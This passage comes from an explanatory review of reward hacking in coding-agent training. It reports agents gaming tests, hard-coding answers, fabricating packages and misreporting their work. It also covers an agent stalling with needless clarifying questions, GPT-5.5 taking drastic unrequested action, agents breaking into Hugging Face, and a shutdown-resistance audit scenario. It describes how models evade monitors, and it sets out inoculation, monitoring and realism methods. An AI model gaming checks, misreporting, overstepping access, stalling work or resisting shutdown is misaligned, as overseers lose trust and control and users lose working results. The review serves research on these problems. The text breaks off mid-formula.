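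These figures show that agents use such openings without any training on the task. Ambiguity seems to contribute. In a separate test, all five models exploited the games less when the prompt told them to follow the rules or forbade hacking, though even the ban did not stop it completely. The effect of open-endedness is less certain, because Roth and colleagues did not compare these games with versions that had no extra files. They also acknowledge that an agent may open a file out of curiosity. However, in ten-game runs of Wordle, models that had read the answer once almost always did so again, which is hard to explain as curiosity.

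Another of their experiments suggests that a richer setting can sometimes help. They varied how hard the solution was to find, from a file whose location was given in the prompt to an encrypted file among many irrelevant folders. Models exploited the solution less often when it was harder to find, so extra files can hide a shortcut as well as create one. In training, hiding the shortcut might only delay the problem, much as mixing in ordinary tasks did for Shen's agents.

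Ambiguity is common in real requests. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a benchmark that Cursor built from its engineers' actual sessions. The benchmark's median task description is 390 characters long, compared with medians of 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks Cursor used for comparison. Cursor's tasks also require larger changes, with a median of 181 lines compared with 7 to 10. A developer could reduce misunderstandings by making the instructions clearer, but the agent would then get less practice at working out what a user wants.

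### Does cleaning make a task less authentic?

Removing files and blocking the network can reduce the realism that made real repositories attractive, depending on what the original programmer had available.

| What developers remove | Did the original programmer have it? | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| Later commits and releases | No | Nothing the original task required |
| Leftover copies of the finished code | No | Nothing, if other necessary software stays |
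| Earlier commits | Yes | Clues to why the code is written as it is |
| Internet access | Yes, but without the fix | Documentation and discussions of similar problems |

The fix did not exist when the programmer began work, so deleting later commits makes the task closer to the original situation. Most developers keep the earlier commits. Superconductor, a company that ran its own tests of coding agents, says it does this so that the task still represents real engineering. *One to More, More to One* (2026) also keeps old version labels, because some projects cannot be built without them. But *AuraForge* (2026) describes removing the history entirely. Its developers had found that agents retrieved the original code in 16% of 5,174 runs, mostly from the history, although the instructions forbade it. Removing the history is simpler to enforce, but agents trained this way never practise using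 it to understand a project's code.

Whether to allow internet access is a harder choice. In the audit described in *Avalon-M1*, agents fetched the repository or the fix from the web in 24 of 66 sessions after the developers had cleaned the history. Cursor examined benchmark runs by Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max and found that the model had located the fix on the public web in 57% of them and in the repository's history in 9%. Cutting off access prevents this but makes the setting less realistic, since programmers use the web constantly and Composer 2 has a web search tool. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) instead blocks requests that resemble earlier attempts to retrieve a solution and leaves legitimate resources available. Such rules keep more of the real setting but may miss new ways to find the answer.

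One could also reasonably object to calling the web searches cheating. A programmer who meets an old bug should look for a published fix, and installing the newer version is often the best solution. By that standard, the artificial part of the task is requiring the agent to solve a problem that someone has already solved. That requirement makes sense if the purpose is to train agents for bugs that nobody has fixed yet, since they will have no published fix to look up when they work on those.

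Developers can therefore judge each part of the training setting by whether the agent will have it in real use. Earlier history and documentation will usually be available, but the answer will not. Thaman's hardened tasks were no harder to complete, but this does not show whether agents trained in cleaned repositories do better on new bugs. To find out, researchers would need to train otherwise identical agents in cleaned and uncleaned copies of the same repositories, then test both on bugs without a published fix.

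### Training on live users

Even a clean repository doesn't include the user who asked for the work. Cursor's developers find the computer much easier to simulate than the user. They try to match real sessions closely, partly because, according to Cursor's research lead in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, the model sometimes notices that a setting is simulated and behaves differently. In March 2026, Cursor described a way to train without simulating the session.

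*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor deploys a version of its model and records how users respond. Software converts billions of tokens (the small units of text a model processes) from these interactions into rewards. The developers update the model, check that it hasn't become obviously worse, and release it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours, so users can receive several new versions in a day.

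The company ran an A/B test that gave different users different versions of Composer 1.5. The model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied replies 3.13% less often, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. These are modest improvements on measures that matter to users. Jackson and colleagues do not report the number of users, the margins of error or the starting rates, so it is hard to judge how reliable or large the gains were. If the rewards used similar measures, some improvement on them was to be expected.

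Cursor trained a coding model on interactions with real users, and the model still learned to hack its reward. The model has to make a tool call in the correct format to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls from the training data, so the model never received a negative reward for them. It learned to make an invalid call on tasks where it was likely to fail.

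Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and an attempt discarded for an invalid call counts as 0. On a task with a 20% chance of success, an honest attempt earns an average of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the model does better by making an invalid call. Jackson and colleagues say that the model broke its calls deliberately, but the update rule could produce this behaviour without a plan. Training makes failed honest attempts less likely and leaves discarded ones alone, so invalid calls become relatively more common. Cursor fixed this by keeping invalid calls in the data as negative examples.

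The other exploit was harder to distinguish from good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, so it could avoid a penalty for bad code by not writing any. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. These are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the model asked so many that it edited far less often. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the behaviour, though it does not say exactly how. Under a similar incentive, where only violations affected their reward, Li and Shi's agents went further and did nothing at all.

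### Does real use make exploits more common or easier to notice?

Jackson and colleagues claim that real use gives a model more to exploit, because every stage between the user's action and the reward can contain a flaw. This is plausible, since a system that has to interpret people's reactions has more parts than one that runs tests. But their two examples are weak evidence, because both flaws were in how Cursor selected data or calculated rewards, and either could occur in a simulation.

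Zhang and colleagues had a similar problem with invalid tool calls in simulated office work. Their language-model grader was too lenient and gave one attempt full marks despite 90 rejected calls. Soon every attempt at these tasks contained invalid calls, and the training collapsed. Small penalties and shorter attempts did not prevent further collapses. The problem stopped when the researchers also ended an attempt at its first invalid call and gave it no reward. The leaks in old repositories also come from simulation, because when a real user has a new bug, there is no existing fix for the agent to find. Real use therefore removes some opportunities for shortcuts and adds others, and Cursor has not published a count of either.

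Cursor also claims that real users make cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas a user who needs working code will object. The task in which children ordered minivans by telephone had the same advantage, because the answer had to make sense to someone who would act on it. Users would notice an agent that keeps asking questions or fails to run a command.

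However, Cursor says it caught the unnecessary questions through monitoring, and does not credit users' complaints. Monitoring also found the recovered code in Composer 2.5's simulated tasks. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* says the developers also watched for odd habits in simulated training, such as long reasoning written into code comments. Monitoring works in both settings, but none of these accounts compares how quickly it finds problems in each.

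Users are also less likely to notice faults that do not interrupt their work. Code that hides an error message, like some of the code from Xiaomi's less closely graded model, may look fine and stay in a project for months. Cursor usually gets user feedback within an hour, so the edit would count as a success long before anyone discovered the problem. Jackson and colleagues write that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want. Reward hacking violates that condition, and a satisfied user is only partial evidence that it holds.

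As agents take on longer jobs, Jackson and colleagues expect users to return every few hours or less often, and to judge a complete result instead of a single edit. Users' judgments should then better reflect whether the work is useful, but users will have seen less of how the agent did it.

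## Prompts that forbid or permit the shortcut

A user who will judge only the finished work can still tell the agent beforehand which methods are acceptable. At test time, the agent's existing habits can weaken the effect of this instruction. During training, the instruction also affects which habits the agent acquires, and forbidding a shortcut can make the agent more likely to learn it.

### A validity rule for prediction tasks

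In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave agents tables of data and asked them to write programs that predict one column from 50 others. The agents tried to improve their score on a public test set, and the researchers scored the final program on hidden data. Each of the three tasks contains an optional shortcut that raises the public score but fails on the hidden data.

In one task, every row belongs to an entity, such as a particular device, and the value to predict is

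y = β·x + b_e + noise

Here x stands for the 50 features, β for fixed weights that a program can learn, and b_e for device e's offset. The offset is random, so it can't be predicted from the features alone. But each device has four rows in the training data and one in the public test, all with almost the same features. A program can therefore average the four known values instead of learning the weights.

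The features account for about 40% of the variance in y, the offset for 40% and noise for 20%. If the total variance is 1, a program that learns β perfectly leaves 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 unexplained, so its typical error is √0.6, or 0.77. A program that averages a device's four earlier values has a typical error of √(0.2 + 0.05) = 0.50, because all that remains is the noise in the new row and a quarter as much from the average. The hidden data contains new devices with no earlier values, so a program that relies on averaging can only guess the overall mean.

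| Method | Error on public test | Error on hidden data |
|---|---|---|
| Learn from the features | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Average the device's earlier values | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Across seven agents and 1,258 runs, two language-model judges classified 57.1% of the final programs as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% on the device task but 16.3% on a task where the labels were random, so the honest result was to find no pattern.

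In half of the runs, the prompt included a validity rule. Under this rule, improvements that depended on leaked data, duplicates or entities that appeared in both sets did not count, and agents had to discard and report them. The reward hacking rate was 54.0% with the rule and 60.2% without it, a drop of only 6.2 percentage points. Most of the drop came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate fell by 8.9 points, and the changes for the other five agents could be due to chance.

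Prasad and colleagues also asked four of the agents to label each experiment as valid, invalid or unsure. Among runs with at least one recorded experiment, the rate was 55.6% without this request and 56.3% with it.

The rule changed how agents described their work more than what they submitted. In matched pairs of runs where the agent used the shortcut both with and without the rule, the share in which it presented the shortcut as a success fell from 55.5% without the rule to 36.6% with it. The share in which it called the method invalid but submitted the program anyway rose from 9.7% to 26.5%.

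Misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main cause of the hacking, because most agents kept averaging even when the rule explicitly forbade it. Without the rule, some agents may have reasonably read the task as allowing averaging. The basic instructions did not say whether the program would have to handle new devices, and a company that expects more readings from the same devices would want a program to use their past values.

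### Agents that invent missing packages

A prohibition can work much better when the agent also has an acceptable way to stop. Matter (2026), in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, studied agents that install the packages a software project needs and run its tests. In each test project, the agent couldn't access one package, for example because it was on a company's private server. The agent could make the tests pass only by writing a fake package or changing the tests, so the correct response was to report failure.

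With no rule against it, SetupX, an existing agent of this kind, fabricated the package in all 16 runs. Matter then added a rule to the prompt that forbade substitutes and told the agent to report that setup was impossible. The agent still fabricated the package in 15 of 24 runs. In one of them, it acknowledged the rule, described its fake package as "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround", and created it. When the same rule was in the project's documentation instead, which many agents never opened, 21 of 24 runs ended in fabrication.

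Matter built a simpler agent to compare several remedies. The table shows how many of 16 runs ended in fabrication with each of two models.

| Addition | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 16 |
| Tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
| General policy against reward hacking | 16 | 16 |
| General policy and reporting tool | 16 | 5 |
| Policy that also forbids substitute packages | 14 | 3 |
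| Policy that forbids substitutes, and reporting tool | 2 | 0 |
| Direct rule in the prompt to stop and explain | 3 | 0 |
| Direct rule and reporting tool, with the run ending after a report | 0 | 0 |

Neither a way to stop without completing the task nor a general policy helped by itself. The prompt had to name the forbidden act, much as pupils responded better to a prompt inside a particular problem than to a general warning. Qwen also needed a clear way to end the run. With the direct rule alone, it fabricated in three of 16 runs and kept working until the step limit in the other 13. When a report ended the run, it reported failure in 15 of 16. With these remedies, the agents still set up a third project, which had no missing package, in every run, so the remedies did not make them give up too easily.

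The experiment covers only two impossible projects, so small differences between rows could be due to chance. Programmers normally write stand-ins for missing packages when testing, so an agent given no rule may not have known that a stand-in was unacceptable here.

The rest of the prompt can also make a good rule ineffective. When Matter added the most successful combination to Repo2Run, another existing agent, the tests still passed in 13 of 16 runs, even with the same kind of reporting tool. The number fell to zero once Matter replaced Repo2Run's prompt and stopped reminding the agent after every step to pass the tests.

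Matter also cites results from ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions. Telling GPT-5 to stop and report the conflict reduced cheating from 92% to 1% on simple tasks, but only from 66% to 54% on tasks in whole repositories. Letting it ask for human help brought cheating on the repository tasks down to 9%. The richer setting evidently did not make the instruction more effective, though the repository tasks also differed in other ways.

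### Why a ban can fail in training

Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained four open models on programming problems with three known exploits. The prompt described the exploits and told the models not to use them. All four learned to use them under most training settings.

The update rule shows why. If p stands for the instructions that accompany task x, the rule becomes

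Δθ = η · (r − b) · ∇ log π(y | x, p)

Suppose a prompt forbids tampering with the tests, but an attempt that tampers earns a high reward. The update then trains the agent to ignore the prohibition, making it more likely to tamper when the instructions forbid it.

Inoculation prompting reverses the instruction:

1. The developer adds a sentence to the training prompt that permits or requests the shortcut.
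2. The model attempts the task under this prompt, and the grader scores the attempt as usual.
3. The update makes rewarded attempts more likely under the same prompt.
4. The developer removes the sentence before people use the model.

The model may still learn the shortcut, but as something it does with permission. Developers hope it will not treat the shortcut as disobedience or use it without permission. Those who train on a fixed set of examples skip the second step and add the sentence to the examples.

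In recontextualization, the model answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour and is then trained on those answers paired with a prompt that permits it (summarised in Africa and Holmes, 2026, *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*).

| Method | Prompt while the model answers | Prompt in the update |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Forbids the shortcut | Forbids the shortcut |
| Inoculation prompting | Permits the shortcut | Permits the shortcut |
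| Recontextualization | Discourages the shortcut | Permits the shortcut |

Suppose a model tampers with the tests in one of ten attempts when told to solve the problem honestly. Under a permissive prompt it might have tampered in five, so recontextualization gives training fewer exploits to reinforce. The update also treats the one exploit as permitted, so it does not reward disobedience. The disadvantage is that training adjusts the model's behaviour under a prompt it did not see when it produced the answers. The open-source experiments below tested inoculation prompting, so they do not show how well recontextualization works.

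### What permission prevents

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues ran the best-known test of inoculation in reinforcement learning at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They trained models on the company's own coding environments, which contained exploitable flaws. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that models that learned the exploits also began to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share their developers' aims. Researchers call this spread from a narrow bad habit to general misconduct "emergent misalignment".

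When the training prompt described reward hacking as acceptable, the models still hacked, but the hacking did not generalize in this way. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* lists two other remedies that worked in the same study: preventing the hacking and using more varied safety training. Africa and Holmes note that Anthropic has since used the prompt-based remedy, called inoculation, in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

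Jose and Stastny reproduced the main result with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests and trained the model five times in each condition. By the end of training, the models that learned to hack did so in nearly every attempt. They then averaged ten measures of misconduct, including whether the model would frame a colleague for a trading violation. Without inoculation, the hacking models scored between 0.25 and 0.36, where higher is worse. Inoculated models also hacked, but scored about the same as models that never learned to hack.

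Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model the same permission before reinforcement learning began. They trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model came to praise reward hacking and defended that view when challenged. But after it learned to hack, its misconduct scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than with no inoculation. Background information about why a shortcut is acceptable therefore did not substitute for permission in the task prompt. The result comes from one model and one environment, and a larger or more specific set of documents might work better.

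Golechha and colleagues found no clear benefit from inoculation. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with six different prompts. It learned to hack with all of them, and it did so soonest when the prompt encouraged hacking. Inoculation prompts resulted in the most misconduct on two of their tests. This is weaker evidence than Jose and Stastny's because they ran training only once for each prompt. Reward hacking also didn't consistently lead to wider misconduct in their models, so there was less for inoculation to prevent. They suggest that weaker open models may not associate reward hacking with wrongdoing as strongly as Claude does. If so, telling such a model that hacking is acceptable would change little.

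### Does the shortcut itself disappear?

A model that hacks with permission during training might stop once the permission is gone. This happened in the number puzzles of Khalifa and colleagues, one of the plainest environments. Two Qwen models used the exploit in nearly every training attempt when the prompt encouraged it, but almost never used it in testing, after the researchers removed the encouraging sentence.

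Africa and Holmes found a similar effect when they trained models on fixed examples of code that returns the expected test answers. Their Qwen model wrote such code for 96.3% of new problems without inoculation and 4.9% with it. However, the inoculated version also trained on clean examples, which probably contributed to the drop.

The effect is less dependable in reinforcement learning, where Africa and Holmes describe the protection against reward hacking as only partial. Jose and Stastny show that inoculation can limit wider misconduct even while the model continues to hack during training. A model with no signs of wider misconduct may therefore still be cheating on the tests for its bug fixes.

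Permitting a shortcut can also teach a model one it would rarely have used otherwise. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. In its *Investigating reward hacking*, Qwen 3 models learned exploits very slowly, if at all, unless they were prompted to look for them. Inoculation could therefore create much of the behaviour it is meant to contain if the model seldom tries the shortcut on its own.

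### When the permission comes back

Tying a bad behavior to a prompt during training does not remove the behavior. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with ordinary examples. The model then gave its name as Hitler in 31% of tests that used the same answer format as those examples. The researchers repeated the training with an inoculation prompt, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The inoculated models almost never gave that name without a system prompt, but did so nearly every time the instruction was present. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often triggered the same answer.

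A user might set off such a trigger by accident when telling a coding agent not to tamper with the tests, because the instruction could use much the same words as a training prompt that permitted tampering. Dubiński and colleagues did not test this case, and they trained on examples rather than rewards. In another of their experiments, training on the model's own answers, as reinforcement learning does, reduced the problem but did not remove it. The original inoculation prompt produced misaligned answers about 12% of the time, compared with 22% after training on another model's answers.

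Africa and Holmes tried to make the trigger impossible to type by replacing the English sentence with a new token that existed only in the model's vocabulary, then removing the token after training. When a user typed the original English instruction to write code for the test answers, Qwen did so 76% of the time after ordinary inoculation and 30% of the time after training with the token, close to the 32% before any training. However, the method failed to prevent flattery and harassment, and Africa and Holmes conclude that it hides the behavior instead of removing it.

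### Penalties that depend on a monitor

Inoculation leaves the reward for the shortcut in place. A penalty like Shen's changes the reward, but applying it requires detecting violations, and most developers have to do that with a monitor that makes mistakes.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compared inoculation with penalties for detected hacks in one coding and one medical conversation environment. The best methods performed about as well as training without the loophole and did not significantly increase reward hacking, but results varied between training runs.

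In a later study, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) show how much depends on the monitor. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on coding problems where it could replace the function that runs the tests, and repeated each experiment ten times. One monitor was a larger language model that judged the answers. Another was a probe, a small classifier that reads Qwen3-4B's internal activity.

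Penalties based on these monitors failed in most runs, because the model learned to hack in ways they missed. Its coding performance also suffered. With the judge, it ended only slightly above its level before training, and with the probe, slightly below. Artificial monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time did at least as well as real ones of similar or higher accuracy. The artificial monitors' mistakes were random, so the model could not learn which hacks would escape detection.

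A monitor can work without catching every hack if honest work pays better on average. In this environment, passing the tests earned 3 points and code that ran earned another 0.5. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of hacks and a hack it catches keeps only the 0.5. The average reward for hacking is then

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

Wong and colleagues estimate that an honest attempt earned an average reward of about 1.25, given that the model solved roughly 35% of the problems. On harder problems, that average would fall while the reward for hacking stayed at 0.8. This is consistent with their finding that including easier problems in training reduced reward hacking with or without a monitor.

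The monitor also worked better when it had relevant examples. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on hacks from three unmonitored runs, then repeated those runs with a penalty. None of the three ended in reward hacking, and the probe suppressed it in seven new runs. To build such a probe, a developer must first let the model hack and then recognise the hacks. Recognising them is easier with one known loophole than in a large codebase.

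Combining a penalty with inoculation could reduce detected shortcuts and limit the harm from those the monitor misses. But the permissive prompt would probably produce more hacks for the monitor to catch, and the penalty would contradict the prompt. Recontextualization might work better with a penalty, since the model would still answer under a prompt that discourages hacking.

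## Realistic tests and agents that reason about the grader

A monitor can penalise only the cheating it catches. If an agent could not tell a test from real use, or could not guess what the grader would check, its safest option would be to do the task, and developers might not need to catch as much cheating. Cursor trains on real users partly in this hope. The two conditions are separate, since an agent can know that it is being tested without knowing what the grader will check.

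Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the test will underestimate how often it cheats in real use. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier safety tests in which some models said they suspected a test 17–21% of the time. The true rate may be higher, since a model can suspect a test without saying so.

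### Making an audit look like real work

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, studied whether more realistic tests change how often a model cheats. They used Petri, a tool in which one language model (the auditor) tests another (the target). The auditor invents a situation, plays the user and makes up the results of the target's commands. The researchers measured the realism of these audits with a realism win rate:

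1. They pair the record of an audit with the record of a real coding session.
2. Another language model, the judge, reads both and picks the one that looks more like real use.
3. They repeat the comparison with other real sessions, 25 in the main experiment.
4. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the audit.

For example, an audit that fools the judge in 5 of 25 pairs has a realism win rate of 20%. If the judge were guessing, the rate would be about 50%. Kissane and colleagues preferred this measure to asking a judge to rate each record separately, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently rated real sessions as tests.

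The experiment used five scenarios, including bugs in a database tool, a plotting library and a program that writes web tables. In each, the auditor gives the target a codebase with a real bug and a failing test, and asks it to repair the code without changing the tests. But the test also contains a requirement that no repair can satisfy. An honest agent would fix the bug and explain that the test is impossible to pass. Kissane and colleagues ran each scenario ten times with each version of Petri, for a total of 50 audits per version.

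The ordinary version of Petri makes up the target's standing instructions, tools and code. When Petri was given real ones to copy or adapt, the average realism win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The judge flagged the audit as "too clean" much less often, but it found slightly more inconsistencies in the command results, probably because the auditor had a more complicated environment to keep track of.

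The target, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not hack significantly more or less often in the realistic audits. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model known for reward hacking, hacked slightly more often in them, but the margins of error were wide. Neither result is evidence that a more realistic setting makes an agent more honest.

There are several reasons to interpret this cautiously. The judge still identified the audit in about two-thirds of pairs, and Kissane and colleagues point out that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain it is in real use. The auditor was also instructed to try other wordings if the target behaved well, and retrying until the target cheats could hide a difference between the two settings.

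The experiment also tested models that had already finished training, with no reward or weight updates, so it cannot show what they would have learned from training in realistic environments. A setting that makes little difference to a trained model could still affect which habits a model acquires during training.

### When the task gives the test away

Real tools and code helped much less in a scenario with higher stakes. The target, Claude Sonnet 4, works on coding tasks until an alert announces that a newer model will replace it, and it can try to prevent its shutdown. Kissane and colleagues compared these audits with a mix of real coding sessions and real conversations, some of which involved harmful requests or users in unusual situations. Even with the real materials, the realism win rate was close to 0%. Rewriting the scenario as a more ordinary research project raised it to 15.0%,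 and adding the real materials to this version raised it only to 19.3%.

The judge treated the situation itself as a sign of a test. When it compared real records with one another, it also tended to pick the harmful conversations as the tests. A dangerous event can therefore look staged even when it is real, and making the surrounding details more realistic does little to change that. This matters less when testing for ordinary reward hacking, because failing tests are a routine part of programming.

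In September 2026, Ahlqvist and colleagues tried two further ways to make Petri's audits more realistic. In critique refinement, the auditor drafts its next message or command result, and a copy of the target model criticises whatever looks artificial. The auditor then revises the draft, and the copy chooses the more lifelike of the original and the revision. In the main experiment, the auditor did this with four drafts at a time, revised each twice and used the best. The next table gives the results for 149 scenarios covering many kinds of misbehaviour.

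| Target model | Realism win rate, ordinary audits | Realism win rate with critique refinement | Concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

The other method runs the target inside a real coding program, such as Claude Code, so that its instructions and tools match those in actual use. In coding scenarios, this raised the realism win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6, but the rate reached only 2% or 3% for the other four models. Combining the two methods worked better than either alone, but the strongest models could still tell most audits from real sessions when asked to compare them.

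The refined audits also posed different temptations, which were less blunt and developed more gradually, so these changes in behaviour do not show that models misbehave more when they believe a situation is real. In the ordinary audits, GPT-5.5 often took drastic, unrequested action, such as emailing a regulator after it found evidence of wrongdoing and could not reach a person. The refined audits usually gave it someone to contact, and it raised the problem with them instead. Sonnet 4.6 refused openly harmful requests in the ordinary audits but went along with similar harm when it appeared within routine work. Opus 4.8 had longer tasks and sometimes reported actions it had not taken.

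Ahlqvist and colleagues also found that the audits strayed further from their intended subject as the auditor made them more realistic. A test can therefore become more realistic but cover less of the behaviour it was meant to measure.

### Changing what a model believes about the grader

Concealing the test matters more if agents are reward-seeking, meaning that they do what they believe the grader rewards rather than what their developers want. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because both kinds of agent behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguished the two by changing what models believed about the grader.

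The researchers did not simply state the grader's preferences in the prompt, because a capable model may disbelieve an odd statement or recognise it as a test. In one trial, a model reasoned that it should side with users because the graders would reward that, so its apparent loyalty to users was another form of reward-seeking.

Researchers trained models on thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and company memos, that stated the grader's preferences as fact. The documents did not describe how AI models behaved, so a model could not copy the behaviour from them. This training changes what the model believes before it sees the task.

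A single new belief would still be ambiguous. If a model learns that the grader likes a certain coding style and starts using it, the model may have inferred that users like it too. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of each model on opposite sets of documents. In one set, the grader prefers A and another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers B. In the other set they swap preferences. The measure is

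gap = R(grader prefers A, other prefers B) − R(grader prefers B, other prefers A)

where R is how often the model does A. A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points, one that always follows the other authority has a gap of −100, and one that ignores both has a gap of 0.

The researchers applied this method to checkpoints (copies saved during training) of OpenAI's o3. The checkpoints came from a reinforcement-learning run that aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it needs the tool to finish. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

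| What the documents taught | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty, and OpenAI's leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |
| Gap | 16 points | 78 points |

Further training made the model's honesty depend much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. The late checkpoint was less honest than the earlier one when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and more honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in a task where the model could falsify reports to a regulator.

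They also tested harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, across 14 coding evaluations. On average, the gap in favour of the grader grew during training, while the gaps between other authorities changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints had just become better at absorbing the documents. The growth was clear on short programming problems but mixed on some longer coding tasks.

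As a check, Højmark and colleagues applied the method to models that another organisation, Redwood Research, had trained to reward-hack. In one test of coding style, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for the version trained to hack. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 2 points for the original and 15 for the trained version. The documents did not mention the hacks those models had learned, so the training apparently affected more than those specific behaviours.

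The evidence about how reward-seeking grows comes from a single training run, and the released version of o3 had further training. The extra documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers did not intend. For example, the early checkpoint broke its promise less often than before under both sets of documents, apparently because they made it reason more about honesty. This side effect does not explain why the gap between the two sets became so much larger in the late checkpoint.

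If the result holds more widely, varied training may not reduce reward-seeking the way moving the coin helped in CoinRun. A reward-seeking agent will do well in any environment, however varied or lifelike, if it correctly guesses what the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues point out that training then cannot penalise the underlying strategy.

### Visible and hidden scoring

Making the grader harder to predict might remove that advantage. A 2025 comparison by METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, offers some support. METR found reward hacking much more often on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks where agents could see how the scoring worked, than on another set of tasks where the scoring was generally hidden. An agent that can read the scoring code can look for flaws in it before doing any work.

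But the two sets also contained different kinds of work, so visibility may not explain the whole difference. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in testing language models, warns that METR's hacking rates are specific to the tasks and to the software that ran the agents. It recommends reporting whether agents could inspect the tests and whether the behaviour persists after the loophole is closed. The rates can also be hard to measure from a small number of attempts. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a one-week replication, describes a set of ten attempts, seven of which looked genuine.

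In Thaman's chained tasks, exploits were most common when the last step had hidden scoring, which suggests the opposite of METR's results. Both results could be right, because an agent may also cheat when it cannot check its own work. A cleaner experiment would use the same tasks, with the scoring visible in half of the runs and hidden in the rest.

Hiding the scoring also gives agents a reason to try to find out how it works. Højmark and colleagues describe METR's 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR concluded that they seemed to have done this mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

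### Flexible pursuit of reward, or habits left by training?

Such incidents differ from many people's everyday experience of the same models, and in 2026 researchers and users argued online about why. One view was that a model cheats mainly when its situation resembles a graded episode, meaning a self-contained task with a clear goal and an obvious way to score the result. Many programmers see no sign of cheating when a model discusses a design or writes a function. A model that looked for an answer key in every conversation would waste so much time that few people would use it.

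On this view, flexible pursuit of reward also differs from habits left by training. An agent that pursues reward changes its methods when it learns that something else will earn more, whereas a habit continues even when the evidence shows that it no longer achieves anything. For example, a model may keep using stock phrases that appealed to a grader in training, even after the user objects and the model correctly explains why they are annoying. Most faults in everyday use are habits, on this account, and flexible pursuit of reward appears mainly in tasks that look graded.

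Critics reply that the belief experiment shows models adapting to what they think the grader wants. They also report that models cheat in ordinary programming, especially when left to work alone. One user asked an agent to continue until a few hundred tests passed, and returned to find that it had disabled 15 of them and hard-coded the answers to ten others. Unlike conversations, such jobs are long and difficult, have an obvious measure of success, and run without anyone correcting the agent. Any of these differences could cause the cheating, so the job's resemblance to a graded episode may not be the main reason.

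The main defender of the graded-episode view accepts the belief experiment, and Højmark and colleagues say that reward-seeking can depend on context. A model might respond to users' wishes in ordinary chat but think about graders in tasks that resemble its training. The two sides mostly disagree about how much real work is of each kind. Researchers could investigate this by giving an agent the same job as a conversation and as a scored task, with the same tools, time and supervision.

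### Would a grader that is harder to guess teach better habits?

One participant in the dispute conjectured that agents' good everyday behaviour comes from their training. Developers may train agents on prompts that resemble real use, such as the middle of a coding session, and grade the work on many criteria at once. If the agent cannot predict which criteria will count, the easiest way to earn a high reward may be to give the user what they want.

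A simple calculation shows when this could work. Suppose that honest work earns the full reward with probability h, and work designed only to satisfy the agent's guess about the grader earns it with probability q. Everything else earns nothing. Training then favours guessing if

q > h

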